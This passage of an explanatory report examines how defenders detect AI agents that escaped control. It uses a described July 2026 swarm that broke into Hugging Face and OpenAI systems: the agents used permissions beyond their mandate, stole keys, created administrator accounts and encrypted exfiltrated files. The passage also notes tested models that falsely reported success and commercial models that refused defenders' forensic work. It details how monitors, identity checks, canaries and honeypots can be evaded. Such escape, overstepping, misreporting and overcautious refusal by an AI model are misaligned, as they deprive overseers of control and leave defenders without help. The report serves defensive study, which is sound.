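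Cancelling exposed tokens alone would not have been enough because, according to noze, the agents later stole a signing key from Hugging Face and could then make identity tokens that passed every cryptographic check. Such a forged token differs from a real one mainly in where it comes from and what its holder does with it. ZenML's *Forensic Analysis of an Autonomous AI Agent Security Breach* (2026) reports that Hugging Face has since added tools that flag tokens used from unexpected places.

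### Hugging Face's alarm in July

Hugging Face had several layers of security software running when the agents broke in. Some monitored how programs behaved on its machines, and a central system collected the logs. A language model then sorted real problems from routine noise in the resulting alerts. According to Hugging Face, the correlation between alerts, rather than any single alert, exposed the intrusion.

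This fits Rob T. Lee's account for the security training organisation SANS. Lee, who co-wrote the Cloud Security Alliance's *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026), described the agents' early probes as signals that were each too weak for anyone to escalate. A conventional system that judged alerts one at a time could have dismissed them all. The language model was useful because it could consider many weak alerts together, at a volume that would have overwhelmed human analysts.

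According to ZenML, the system then connected the signals but rated them as less serious than they were, so it didn't page the on-call staff. According to noze's summary, however, the signals never came together into one picture during the attack. Hugging Face's own disclosure supports ZenML's account that the system connected them. Both summaries agree that the severity rating was too low, a problem that better sensors would not have fixed.

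Hugging Face's disclosure doesn't give the time of the first alert, so how long detection took is unknown, but the agents gained extensive access within hours. By noze's account, on Saturday 11 July they had full control of one machine by 19:53 UTC and had connected it to the company's private network at 21:23. At 22:43, about 18 hours after the first leak, they obtained a credential with administrator rights over several internal clusters. About 5,000 more of the recorded actions followed on Sunday and Monday.

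Once involved, staff identified the faulty part of the dataset-processing system, shut it down and cut off the intruder's network access. They also rebuilt about a third of the company's infrastructure from clean copies. Lee explains that the agents had scattered pieces of benchmark code around, which responders couldn't distinguish from real rootkits (programs that hide an intruder's presence deep in a system).

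Hugging Face was also a destination, because its hacked machines uploaded their results to a public dataset on the site. HiddenLayer's *Field Artifacts from the July 2026 Agent Intrusion* draws on more than 500 files that the agents left in public repositories.

Finding those files by examining every customer's uploads would have run into the base-rate problem. Monitoring the company's own machines is easier because there are far fewer of them and their work is predictable. A production machine that keeps writing to an unfamiliar user's public dataset is unusual, regardless of what the files contain. This may be why a host is better at detecting an intruder in its own systems than stolen data in a customer's account.

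#### When commercial models refused to help

Hugging Face first tried to analyse its records of the attack with two commercial AI models, Anthropic's Opus and Fable. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the models "refused a large part of that work". The analysis required submitting real attack commands and malicious code, and the models' safeguards could not distinguish a defender studying an attack from an attacker preparing one.

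The team switched to GLM-5.2, running on its own hardware, to rebuild the timeline, list the credentials the agents had touched and separate real damage from false trails. Hugging Face says this took hours instead of the usual days. Running the model locally also avoided sending the stolen credentials in the logs to another company.

The agents had compressed and encrypted much of what they took, so a plain search of the logs found only a quarter of the secrets that Hugging Face eventually recovered after decoding the data. Relying on that first search would have left the other three-quarters off the company's list of secrets to cancel, though it also replaced credentials more broadly as a precaution.

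The refusals delayed the work of finding out what had leaked, but not the original alarm, which Hugging Face's own system had already raised. The company advises other defenders to prepare before an incident by choosing and testing a capable model that they can run themselves. It also says that its experience is not an argument against safeguards on commercial models.

### Recognising stolen weights

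Weights are easy to recognise when the file arrives unchanged. A cryptographic hash is a short string computed from every byte of a file. Identical files always have the same hash, and different files practically never do. A developer could give hosting providers the hashes of its weight files without revealing anything useful about the weights. The providers could then check every upload automatically with almost no false alarms, so exact matching largely avoids the base-rate problem.

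Hash matching misses altered copies, because changing a single bit of a file gives it a completely different hash. Even an intruder who isn't trying to hide anything may change the file, as people routinely do when they store weights at lower precision to fit them on cheaper hardware, convert them to another file format, or train them a little further. Encryption also changes the file, so none of the encrypted parts in which the July agents uploaded their stolen archive would have matched a hash of the original.

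Hashing each block of numbers separately would help detect a file that someone had only repackaged, but not one that was encrypted or whose numbers had changed.

Common weight formats list the name and dimensions of each block of numbers at the start of the file, and further training usually doesn't change them. A host could therefore notice a several-hundred-gigabyte upload whose dimensions match no public model. Many companies train private models, so a mismatch would justify questioning the customer but would not prove theft.

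Fingerprinting tries to identify a model from its behavior or internal workings. *LLMmap* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese, 2025) sends models carefully chosen questions and compares their answers. It distinguished 42 model versions with over 95% accuracy, using as few as eight questions. This method doesn't require access to the model file, but someone must be able to question the model. A host can't do that if it only stores an archive or if its customer runs the model privately.

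A host that can open the weights can use stronger methods. *REEF*, a 2025 conference paper by Zhang, Liu and colleagues, compares the internal activity of two models as they process the same text. The method still recognised related models after further training, removal of some weights, merging with another model or reordering of their internal parts. The host would have to run the suspect model and obtain matching data from the developer, which is too much work for every upload but reasonable for a few suspicious ones.

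Some developers plant a fingerprint in a model, for example by training it to give a particular odd answer to a secret question. These fingerprints can survive ordinary further training, but they are much less reliable against someone trying to remove or bypass them. In *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* (2025), Nasery, Contente and colleagues designed attacks that bypassed all ten of the recent fingerprinting schemes they tested while keeping the models useful.

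How well these methods work on a modified model therefore depends mostly on who modified it. An agent that compresses a model to fit on a smaller machine would probably leave its fingerprint intact, but one that expects a check and has time to prepare might not. None of the methods in this group works on a model in encrypted storage until someone decrypts it to run it.

Fingerprinting is better for confirming a suspicion than for searching a whole platform. A test that wrongly matched one model in a thousand would be good evidence about a single suspicious upload. On a hub with a million models, the same test would produce about 1,000 false matches, many of them probably legitimate relatives of the same open-weight models.

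### The case for watching model providers

An agent that leaves without its weights has to call a model somewhere, so Bollinger and colleagues favour watching the companies that serve models. They also argue that weight theft is becoming a less central concern, because as models gain more from thinking for longer at run time, an agent's abilities depend increasingly on its access to an API.

A model provider has unusually good evidence. It receives the agent's instructions, the results of its commands and usually its reasoning, all linked to one API key. It could therefore see the agent decide to encrypt an archive that a file host might see only in encrypted form. The provider can also stop the agent by cancelling the key, until the agent finds another.

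People outside the provider can see much less. According to the study, its main detection methods need no privileged access, but many of the most revealing records, including API logs, are private. Anyone watching the network sees only an encrypted connection to a popular service. The argument is convincing for monitoring by providers but much weaker for monitoring from outside, which is the study's main subject.

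The July incident, a few weeks after the study, was a hard test of the idea. OpenAI had the records that the argument relies on, because the agents' models ran on its own hardware throughout, but it still missed the escape for more than eleven days.

OpenAI says the guardrails on its commercial products, which it had switched off for the test, would have detected the activity as unsafe. If OpenAI is right, the failure shows that records are useless when nobody is checking them, but it is weak evidence about how much a model provider can see. Checks are most likely to be off during a developer's internal tests.

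Precision is a harder problem for the argument, because security professionals legitimately send attack code to model providers every day. The safeguards that would flag an agent attacking Hugging Face are similar in purpose to the ones that blocked Hugging Face's own responders. If a provider cut off everyone who sent attack code, it would stop some escaped agents but also block many defenders. The provider would also need other evidence, such as a leaked key, a sudden change in how a customer uses an account, or a complaint from a victim.

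An agent may also not need a commercial model. In *Position*, a paper about the limits of regulating AI model by model, Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026) point out that a weaker model can close part of the gap with a stronger one by using more computation per task. In one of their examples, a method that combines and refines many attempts brought an open 4-billion-parameter model up to the level of o3-mini, a larger OpenAI reasoning model. In another, DeepSeek-V3.2 beat the generally stronger Gemini 3 on several benchmarks by generating 1.5 to 2.5 times as much reasoning text.

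They worry that malicious people will turn to open-weight models to avoid the safeguards on commercial ones, and an agent could do the same.

An agent that rents a processor to run an open-weight model avoids the model provider's scrutiny, but it has to pay a cloud company or run up charges on a hijacked account. The longer the model thinks, the more processor time it uses and the higher the bill. The cloud company can see the processor-hours, the bill and the network traffic. It can't see the agent's reasoning unless it inspects the machine, and from the metadata alone the agent looks much like any other customer running a trained model.

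## Checking who opens a cloud account

A cloud company can also check who a customer is before the customer has used its service. These know-your-customer (KYC) checks come from banking, where the law requires them to hinder money laundering. They only matter if an AI agent has to open an account. For an agent doing so without an accomplice, they look like a serious obstacle, because it has no face, no passport and usually no bank account.

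### What each check establishes

Providers can ask for more proof as a customer's use grows.

| Check | What the customer supplies | What an agent acting alone would need |
|---|---|---|
| Contact | Email address, phone number | An inbox and a number that can receive codes |
| Payment | A card or other means of payment | Money, or somebody else's card |
| Identity | A government ID, often with a selfie | A convincing forgery, or a real person's identity |
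| Ownership | Company registration, names of the people in control | A registered company |
| Continued checks | An explanation when use grows or changes | A believable purpose, and money for a larger bill |

Contact and payment checks show that someone can receive a message and pay a bill, but they reveal little about who that is. Free services often require only an email address. PyPI doesn't require identity documents, and Claude Mythos 5 managed to open an account there during its test.

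Ownership checks identify a company's beneficial owners, the people who really own or control it. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, take their definition from US financial rules, which count anyone who has substantial control of the company or owns at least 25% of it. They suggest that providers collect proof of incorporation, a tax number and a list of directors, along with each owner's date of birth, home address and ID number. The provider would then check these against government registries.

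That comparison is harder to get past than a request for documents. An agent can generate a picture of a company certificate, but it can't easily put a matching entry in a government database. A real person's leaked details would match, however, so the provider uses the selfie to check whether the applicant is that person.

### Whether an agent can pass

The UK AI Security Institute's *RepliBench* has 20 groups of tasks covering the skills an AI would need to copy itself across the internet. In one group, the model must sign up for Amazon's cloud, including simulated email and text-message verification. In another, it must make a selfie and a photograph of an invented ID card that match well enough to fool a simple know-your-customer (KYC) system.

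In 2025 the institute ran seven leading models on these tasks, and all of them failed the ID check completely. Many tried to draw a card with a basic graphics library, while others used an image generator or combined the two. The same models were good at navigating cloud providers' websites, renting machines of the right size and handling cryptocurrency. In 15 of the 20 task groups, the best model had a more than 50% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. On the hardest versions, that fell to nine groups. So at that time the ID check stopped models that could mostly handle the steps before it.

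That result is now out of date. Better image generators came out soon after the tests, and the institute expected scores on the ID check to rise substantially. The scores may also have understated what the 2025 models could do, since some models noticed that they were in a simulation and refused to continue, and others reported success without doing anything. But the institute's KYC system was deliberately simple. A commercial one might ask for live video or search a registry, which would make it harder to fool.

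A check that stops nearly every forged identity may still not stop a group that keeps trying, since one accepted account may be all the group needs. If each forgery has a 1% chance of getting through, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. With 700 attempts, one for each agent that joined the attack on Hugging Face, it is over 99.9%. These figures assume the attempts are independent, so they overstate the agents' chances if the provider notices hundreds of bad forgeries arriving together.

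The incidents of 2026 offer only indirect evidence of whether an AI agent can pass a proper document check. The fake identities that CBS News described in August show a willingness to try, and the PyPI account shows that an agent can get through a sign-up with few checks, but neither case involved a proper document check. It would be unwise to assume that late-2026 models still fail one.

### Accounts that already exist

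The agents in July mostly avoided sign-up checks by using accounts that other people had opened. According to OpenAI, the agent that found 14 Hugging Face logins first confirmed that the accounts could write to the platform, then posted the logins on the message board for the other agents. An agent running GPT-5.6 Sol used an exposed login to create a new repository. This created a new landing point on Hugging Face without a new account, so there was no sign-up to check. The agents did not need a login on Modal.

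The attack on OpenAI's own systems on 19 July is an even clearer example. Agents obtained cloud credentials and used them to create load balancers in OpenAI's public cloud environment. Load balancers direct internet traffic to a group of machines, and these may have exposed some of OpenAI's internal infrastructure to the internet. The cloud company's customer was OpenAI, which would pass any identity check. Responders also removed 22 administrator accounts that models had created inside OpenAI's systems, where no outside provider checks who opens an account.

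The main limit on sign-up screening is that stricter checks on new customers will push agents towards existing accounts, as long as working logins are exposed in public. This shift gives defenders some advantage, because a hijacked account, unlike one an agent opened for itself, has an owner who might notice strange activity or an unexpected bill and can cancel the stolen key. But nothing in the published reports suggests that the owners of the accounts used in July raised the alarm, so the advantage may be small in practice.

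Continued checks are more useful here because they can apply to customers who signed up years ago. When an account that has only stored files starts renting graphics processors, the provider can ask its owner to confirm by phone or with a fresh identity check. Someone with only a leaked key couldn't do either. The provider first has to notice the change, which depends on its abuse detection. It also can't ask every time an account starts a machine, since many companies issue keys so that their software can do this without a person present. Asking when an account first uses expensive hardware, or when its spending limit rises, would interrupt far fewer customers.

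### Thresholds in chip-hours

Egan and Heim designed their scheme for different customers. They wanted the US government to know who was training the most powerful models and to be able to stop Chinese military suppliers from renting chips they couldn't legally buy. They proposed full identity and ownership checks only for customers above a computing-power threshold.

Providers can measure this from the bill, since they charge by the chip-hour, meaning one chip for one hour. The number of operations is roughly:

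chips × seconds × operations per second for each chip × share of that speed actually achieved

In *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)*, Heim and Egan (2023) backed a threshold of 10^26 training operations, taken from a US executive order of that year. They estimated that reaching it within 60 days would take 48,000 H100s running at 40% of their top speed. That is about 69 million chip-hours, or roughly $350 million at $5 per chip-hour. The provider would get warnings when a customer reached 50% and 80% of the threshold. A customer who reached the threshold without passing the checks would lose access.

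The case for giving this job to providers rests on their control over the chips as well as the information they hold. A provider can switch off a rented chip at any moment, whereas a government can't recall one after export. Providers could confirm that customers met safety rules before letting them continue, and report those who matched a government list of high-risk features. They would also keep records of the customers they had supplied or refused, for investigators to consult later.

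An escaped agent that aims only to keep working would stay far below this threshold, as it would the EU's. Even a thousand copies, each on two H100s and all charged to the same account, would take two years to trigger the 50% warning. Egan and Heim expected nearly all customers to be either well below the threshold or well above it, which makes the scheme cheap to run. Their paper mainly covers model development and mostly leaves aside the computing used to run finished models.

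They do mention escaped AI in a footnote, where they imagine a model behaving like a computer worm and looking for more computing power so that it can copy itself. They answer that providers should make sure everyone using their chips is a legitimate legal entity, which would mean checking small customers as well. Elsewhere they suggest combining light checks on all cloud customers with thorough ones above the threshold. The light checks are therefore the part of the proposal that could affect an agent, but they are also the least detailed part.

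A provider's sign-up records could be useful even when its checks don't stop anything. Hugging Face and WorkOS both found an intruder they couldn't trace on their own. If an agent escapes while using its operator's verified cloud account, the provider's records can lead investigators to someone able to shut it down. If the agent signed up with a stolen identity, the records lead instead to the person whose identity was stolen.

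### Split purchases and resellers

A customer can stay below a threshold by buying from several companies. Similarly, when US law required banks to report cash transactions above $10,000 in a day, some customers began splitting their money between days and accounts. Ansari considers KYC technically straightforward at one provider but difficult to coordinate between providers, because a customer refused by one company can spread its work over others, including some in other countries.

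As a remedy, Egan and Heim propose that providers compare customers. Competition law may restrict what rival companies can tell each other, so they suggest private set intersection, a cryptographic method that lets two companies find the names on both their lists without revealing the rest. In their later version, a provider would learn only whether a customer near the threshold was also a heavy user elsewhere.

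This would work fairly well against a large company, which needs tens of thousands of connected chips and can't easily pretend to be a hundred small firms, but badly against an agent. An agent needs only a handful of chips, so it doesn't need to split up to stay under a threshold, and if it uses a different false identity at each provider, the lists will have no name in common. Using several providers still helps the agent, because closing one account leaves the others running.

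Resellers make it harder for a provider to know who is using its machines. A reseller rents capacity in bulk and sells it on in smaller amounts, so the provider may have verified the reseller but know nothing about the person using the machines. Resellers could be made to do the checks, and proposed US rules would extend to foreign resellers, but each additional reseller is another company that has to do the checks properly. The experience of banks isn't encouraging. According to Egan and Heim, US regulators did little to enforce bank reporting from 1972 to 1985, and few banks complied. After a $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston, reporting rose sharply, and customers became more evasive.

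### US rules from 2021 to 2026

In 2023, US cloud providers had no duty to verify customers before renting them advanced AI chips. Two presidential orders were meant to change that. One, from January 2021, told the Department of Commerce to propose identity checks on foreign customers of infrastructure providers, which rent out computing and storage. The other, from October 2023, added a requirement to report foreign customers who train large models. The Department of Commerce (2024) combined both requirements in a rule it proposed on 29 January 2024.

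The rule would require providers and their foreign resellers to collect each foreign customer's name, address, source of payment, email address, phone number and the IP addresses used to manage the account, according to the National Law Review. Companies could adapt their programmes to their own risks as long as they met this minimum. The rule would also cover beneficial owners, using the same 25% ownership test as the financial rules.

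Commerce does not appear to have finished the rule. Digital Policy Alert's *User Identification Requirement in Rule to Implement AI Executive Order*, an entry in a public policy tracker, ends with the close of comments on 29 April 2024. Another tracker, AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, still listed the rule as a proposal when its editors collected a copy in March 2025. President Trump had revoked the 2023 order two months earlier, but the identity checks rest on the 2021 order. The 2023 order only led to a proposal, so it provides no evidence of how well such checks work, although Ansari treats it as a working precedent that imposed them.

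Even a finished rule would apply only to foreign customers. An AI agent has no nationality, so whether the provider had to check it would depend on the nationality it claimed.

Newer measures are about China's access to chips. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, took effect on 19 November. It requires a licence to send advanced AI chips to overseas data centres that supply significant computing power to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. Data centres and chip exporters must investigate who directly or indirectly owns their customers. This is the closest current US law comes to the ownership checks that Egan and Heim wanted, but it is an export control, and a small customer signing up for an ordinary cloud account may never encounter it.

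Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's summary, puts the rule's threshold at 12 million units of "total processing performance", with linked data centres counted together. The measure multiplies a chip's speed by the number of bits in each calculation. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold equals roughly 760 H100s, which is far fewer than 48,000 chips but still hundreds of times what one agent needs. The bureau is taking comments on the rule until 19 January 2027.

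In January 2026 the House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 for the Remote Access Security Act, which would let the bureau license the remote use of controlled technology as it licenses exports (Crowell & Moring, *House Passes Remote Access Security Act to Limit Adversaries Remote Access*, 2026). The law firm Freshfields points out that the bill leaves the bureau to choose the countries, products and conditions. The bill also defines remote access as something a foreign person does, so it too is a poor fit for a program acting on its own.

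### Costs and privacy

Egan and Heim acknowledge that KYC is expensive for banks, and cite an estimate that financial-crime compliance cost $274 billion worldwide in 2022. But they argue that banks have to check every customer, while their scheme would affect only a few companies that can afford to train frontier models. Providers already examine buyers that large before signing a contract. In 2023, Heim and Egan wrote that anyone wanting more than 512 AI chips usually had to negotiate with the provider.

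This is a good answer for the proposed scheme, but it doesn't support using KYC against escaped agents. An agent looks like a small customer, so the provider would have to check small customers, and the cost of checking would start to resemble a bank's. If a provider verified a million new customers a year and its check wrongly rejected 1% of them, it would have to turn away 10,000 honest people and businesses, or pay staff to review their cases, to stop perhaps a handful of agents.

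The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024), whose member businesses would have borne much of the cost of the rule, asked the government to study the costs for small companies and the effects on privacy before going ahead. It argued that programmes to deter abuse, based on good security practice, would work better than identity checks. The events of July support part of this argument, since the agents were mostly using accounts that had nothing left to verify. But they also show that abuse detection can't simply replace identity checks, because most of the services the agents used are not known to have noticed them.

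One of two privacy objections is that a provider might start looking at what customers do with their machines. Egan and Heim answer it by relying on billing records, the type of hardware and how the chips are connected. This means the provider can't easily verify what a customer says the machines are for. Some clouds now sell "confidential" computing, which makes it technically impossible for the provider to look inside the machines.

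The other objection is to collecting identity documents at all, and their answer to it is weaker. They note that companies already have the necessary information ready for their banks, so producing it is little trouble. But the cloud company would then hold another copy of its customers' names, home addresses and ID numbers, which data-protection law would require it to protect. A thief who stole that copy would have the information needed to pass another provider's checks. The July agents were good at finding stored secrets, so keeping these records could undermine the defence itself. A provider could reduce the risk by having a specialist firm confirm the customer's identity and keeping only the result, although the specialist would become a more attractive target.

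### When a customer's agent signs up

Many sign-up checks flag forms filled in by a program, which stops making sense where a provider allows customers to have their agents open accounts. A company might want its coding agent to rent a test server, use it for an hour and close it without waiting for an employee. If enough customers did this, automated applicants would be normal, and tests that distinguish people from programs would mostly hinder legitimate agents.

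The provider would have to ask whom the agent represents instead. Egan and Heim's condition that every user be a legal entity could still apply, with the company as the customer and the agent acting for it. This would exclude an agent that represents nobody. But a real company or researcher had launched the agents in the 2026 incidents, often with real permissions, and the agents then went beyond what the operator wanted. OpenAI, for example, had given its agents a shared login to Artifactory to fetch software, and they used it to build their first message board without exploiting any flaw.

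An agent with genuine permission to open cloud accounts could misuse it in the same way, by creating a landing point in its employer's name and passing every identity check with true information. Goemans and colleagues treat the rules for delegating work to agents as a separate layer of governance, alongside rules for clouds. That seems right, because the cloud company can establish who the customer is but can't know what the customer told its agent to do.

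Narrow permissions would limit the damage. The customer could cap the agent's spending, list the services it may use and set the permission to expire. The provider could also report each new account to a person at the customer's company, through a channel that the agent can't read or change. If nobody had asked for the account, the company could then investigate it while it was still new.

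## Canaries and public watching of likely drop sites

The agents that escaped in July 2026 relied heavily on logins that somebody had left in public. Defenders can plant logins in public as one kind of canary. They can also build decoy services for an agent to find, or search public sites for material that has already leaked.

| Design | Who has to run it | What raises the alarm | Main cause of false alarms |
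|---|---|---|---|
| Canary in the protected data | The data's owner, with the service that issued the planted credential | Someone uses the credential | The owner's own AI agents and security tools |
| Decoy service or account | Whoever controls the place where it sits, such as a cloud provider | Someone connects to it | Ordinary bots scanning the internet |
| Crawler of public sites | The site itself, a security company or a research group | Text or a file matches a known pattern | Expired keys, test values and unrelated leaks |

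### A canary in the protected data

Suppose a company creates a cloud key that opens nothing and saves it in the same file as its real keys. An agent copies the file to an outside account, and the company's egress monitoring misses the transfer. Later the agent tries the keys. When it gets to the planted one, the cloud provider refuses the request, records the time and the caller's address, and alerts the company. The company now knows the file has leaked and has a first clue to where the agent is working.

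*PHANTOM* (2026), a paper on generating realistic decoys, points out that planted credentials still work as a trap after exfiltration, even if nobody noticed the breach. The owner can't run the trap alone, because only the service that receives a login attempt can see it.

The alarm also depends on someone using the credential, so an agent that stores the file and never tries the keys won't trigger it. Model weights are even harder to protect this way, because they are only numbers and running them doesn't send an alert. In a report for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, Mittelsteadt, Kraprayoon and colleagues (2026) suggest decoy files that look like weights and raise an alert when anyone reads, edits or moves them. These could catch an agent looking for weights to steal, but the alarm would go off inside the developer's network, not at the destination.

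*Caught in the Act(ivation)* (2026), a paper on credential theft by AI agents, works out the odds of an alarm. If there are *m* real credentials and *k* canaries, and a thief who can't tell them apart picks one at random, the chance of detection is:

(1 − β) × k / (m + k)

Here β is the chance that the detector misses a canary the thief took. With eight real keys, two canaries and a detector that never misses, a thief who tries one key at random has a 20% chance of being detected. The chance rises to 53% if the thief tries three keys, and to 100% if the thief tries all ten. Agents often try them all. The July agent that found 14 Hugging Face logins tested them before sharing them with the others, so a canary among them would probably have triggered an alert.

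The odds drop towards zero if something nearby reveals which key is real, such as a script that uses it. The canary also has to look convincing. In *PHANTOM*'s tests, three models of typical scanning tools flagged 39.1% of the decoys made from generic templates but only 13% of those tailored to a particular organisation. Both kinds scored similarly on correct formatting, so the added detail about the organisation probably explains most of the difference.

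The usual argument for canaries, that honest users have no reason to touch them, applies less to honest AI agents. Tracebit, a company that sells canaries, warns that coding agents on engineers' laptops read everything they can reach, including canaries. Its customers want to know whether an alert came from a developer's agent or an attacker's. Raising an alarm only when someone uses a canary credential, not when someone reads it, should remove many of these false alarms.

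Legitimate agents can still trigger canaries. In one experiment in *Optional Traps* (Ghifiardi, 2026), a legitimate agent had the correct key in its instructions. It fetched a page that seemed to leak a different key, used that one instead, and lost its access. The paper recommends treating use of the bait as strong but inconclusive evidence and responding with something reversible, such as a 15-minute block on that one user.

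### Decoys where an agent might go

A decoy server or account, often called a honeypot, looks useful but has no real customers. The defender isolates it from real systems and records everything that happens on it. Mittelsteadt and colleagues trace the idea back to at least 1986, when Clifford Stoll used bait to track a hacker who had broken into a Californian laboratory's computers.

One proposal for detecting an agent with no human accomplice is to place decoys near resources it would need to keep running, such as graphics processors, stores of cloud credentials and cryptocurrency wallets. Cloud companies are well placed to do this. Amazon's MadPot system already runs tens of thousands of sensors that imitate its customers' programs. A cloud provider could also run decoys that look just like the program on Modal that the July agents took over.

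How often decoys would catch an agent depends on how many real targets there are. If 1,000 programs were open by mistake and a provider added 50 decoys, an agent choosing a program at random would hit a decoy 4.8% of the time. If a hundred agents each chose independently, the chance that at least one hit a decoy would be over 99%. The July agents' choices were far from independent because they shared what they found, and one good find could have been enough for all of them. Even so, a swarm is much easier to catch with decoys than a single careful agent.

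Decoys inside a private network raise few false alarms because staff have no reason to visit them, but on the open internet, bots connect to everything. Palisade Research, an AI safety group, put a decoy server online with two tests for AI. The server's text contained hidden instructions to run a command that no person or ordinary bot would run, and a timer measured how fast visitors replied. By early 2026, according to Mittelsteadt and colleagues, the server had recorded over 21 million connection attempts. Fourteen looked like AI agents, and three of those passed both tests.

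That is about one possible agent in every 1.5 million connections, so treating every contact as suspicious is useless on a public server without a second test. The count dates from before the summer's incidents and covers one kind of server, so it is weak evidence of how many agents are active now. The tests also can't distinguish an escaped agent from one working for a criminal, which Mittelsteadt and colleagues call an unsolved problem.

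Decoys also cost from a few thousand dollars to millions, and a badly isolated one can give an intruder a way into real systems.

### Whether agents take the bait

In most published tests, agents readily interact with decoys. Brucato's *Webinar: AI Agents vs. Canaries* (2026) presents Tracebit's results from 951 simulated attacks by ten frontier models on cloud accounts. In 95.9% of the runs where the agent compromised the account, it set off a canary before its first critical action, by a median of eight minutes. Thinkst's *Getting Agents to tell on themselves* (2026) describes a decoy web service that offers to help visiting agents and asks about their plans. Thinkst says the service fooled agents in every internal test, although they sometimes made up their answers, including a fake security key.

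Both companies sell these products, and Thinkst doesn't say how many tests it ran. But OpenAI also recommended deception in its August talk at the Black Hat security conference, according to Thinkst, and OpenAI had just learned a lot about escaped agents.

Ghifiardi's experiments are smaller but independent, and they show when decoys fail. In the first, a 9.7-billion-parameter model had to get records out of a mock service. The service had a fake backup file and a fake internal system as bait, but one of its pages leaked a real key. The model ignored the bait, read the real key and exported the records in six requests. Ghifiardi concludes that an agent with a working route to its goal has no need to explore, so a trap has to be on that route.

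The second experiment did this with a 4-billion-parameter model in 60 sessions.

| What the leaking page returned | Agent exported the records | Agent used the canary and lost access |
|---|---|---|
| The real key | 20 of 20 | – |
| Nothing (page removed) | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| A canary key | 0 of 20 | 19 of 20 |

Removing the leak accounted for all of the prevention. The canary identified the intruder, which a missing page can't do. The models were small and were told which pages to try, so a stronger agent without such instructions could behave differently.

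An earlier result gives only limited evidence that decoys prevent theft. *Perry* (2025) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet stole data in two of ten runs without decoys and in none of the 30 runs with them, ten for each of three ways of using decoys. When decoys were present, the model spent about 90% of its commands on them, but there were only two thefts in all 40 runs. If decoys made no difference, both thefts would still fall among the ten runs without them about 6% of the time.

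#### Agents that suspect a trap

Agents can also recognise decoys, or mistake real targets for them. Tracebit's *Making attacking agents pay* (2026) covers 773 simulated attacks by seven models. To test one defence, the company planted a fake security report that described the real targets as canaries. Among four of the models, the number of runs that reached any target fell from 39 of 40 to 2 of 40. The result shows that agents avoid what they believe to be canaries, so an agent with accurate information about real canaries would presumably avoid those too. *Say Shibboleth* (Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues, 2026) cites work in which one attack tool correctly identified common honeypots 97% of the time when its instructions included clues about them, and 19% of the time without.

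Tracebit found that more capable models are harder to deceive. When Tracebit used all nine of its deceptions together, OpenAI's Astra still reached a target in 8 of 10 runs, while four other models never reached one in 40 runs. Results from weaker models are therefore a poor guide to how a frontier agent would behave.

#### Time to respond

An alarm that sounds eight minutes before the damage helps only if something acts on it in that time. In *Context bombs*, Cox (2026) puts the average time to a critical action at 14 minutes and argues that detection alone isn't enough. In Ghifiardi's cloud test, software blocked the intruder about 0.3 seconds after a decoy raised an alert, without disrupting a legitimate user. In another of the tests, several agents attacked at once. The system blocked each of three agents as soon as that agent used the canary, 39 to 59 seconds after receiving it, and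 left the others alone. Blocking only the agents that use a canary protects innocent users, but against a swarm like July's it would leave hundreds of agents working.

A decoy could also help identify whose agent has escaped, which Hugging Face couldn't do in July. Pasquini and colleagues built services that make visitors write something, such as a short record of a planned change, before giving them fake keys. They picked the right model out of 15 about 90% of the time, using the writing style and any model name the visitor gave. Agents told to hide their identity gave false names, but their writing was still useful evidence. The method can only recognise models the defender has samples from, so it would have struggled with the unreleased research model that did most of July's damage.

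All of these experiments placed decoys near something the agent was trying to steal or break into. None tested whether an agent looking for somewhere to leave its files would choose a decoy over a popular hosting service. It probably wouldn't choose the decoy often, because agents already know about the large code hosts and paste sites, and any of them would work. Decoys at the destination are more promising when they pose as leaked logins or open machines, which agents search for.

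### Secret scanning

Code hosts run the largest working system for watching drop sites, though it wasn't designed with AI in mind. They scan what their users publish for passwords and access keys, most of which programmers have left there by accident.

GitHub, the biggest code host, recognises many keys by their format. When it finds one in a public repository, it forwards the key to the company that issued it, which can then cancel the key or warn its owner, as GitHub's *Improvements to secret scanning and public monitoring* (2026) explains. For some types, GitHub can also check automatically whether the key still works, which helps people deal with live keys first. It also tries to stop leaks before publication. GitHub's *Secret scanning coverage updates* (2026) added four more types of key, including those of the AI company Mistral, to those it blocks by default, even in free public repositories.

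If an agent left a stolen key in readable form in a public repository, secret scanning could make the key useless but would be unlikely to reveal that an agent was involved. GitHub found 39 million leaked secrets in 2024, more than 100,000 a day, and an agent's upload would look like another careless mistake. For a credential, this hardly matters, because cancelling it is the right response whoever leaked it. Secret scanning therefore avoids much of the base-rate problem that makes it hard to search customers' accounts for escaped agents.

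The weak point is the slow response to alerts. *State of Secrets Sprawl 2026*, a report by GitGuardian, which sells secret scanning, found that 64% of the valid secrets it detected in 2022 were still not revoked in 2026. Even GitHub took nine months to clear more than 20,000 alerts across 15,000 of its own repositories. Keys that stay valid for years after exposure can give an agent the access it needs without an accomplice.

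Upload checks also cover only the sites that take part and the formats those sites recognise. An agent whose upload is blocked may move to a site that doesn't check.

### What outsiders recovered in July

The July agents left stolen files in public, and outsiders collected many of them. HiddenLayer, a security company, identified two public Hugging Face repositories through its monitoring during the incident, according to its report *Dead Drops in Public* (2026). Its software listed their contents and history, cataloguing 544 objects and retrieving 510. The uploads ran from 17:01 UTC on 11 July to 01:38 the next morning. Those 8 hours 36 minutes were about 8% of the roughly 108-hour campaign, but they included the period when the agents were gaining control of Hugging Face's internal systems.

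The files included the agents' tools, the output of their commands and stolen data. One file held 55 sets of configuration settings from Hugging Face's internal systems, including a description of how its automation created access tokens for source code. HiddenLayer could follow parts of the attack command by command. It saw the same exploit run against six copies of one program within six minutes, and the same login procedure written from scratch at least three times. The company suggested several explanations, such as limited memory or many copies of the model working in parallel. Wijk and colleagues' finding that about 700 agents took part supports the explanation that many copies worked in parallel.

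HiddenLayer couldn't read a significant portion of the files, because the agents had encrypted them. It also couldn't see how the agents first got in, and it declined to guess at their motives.

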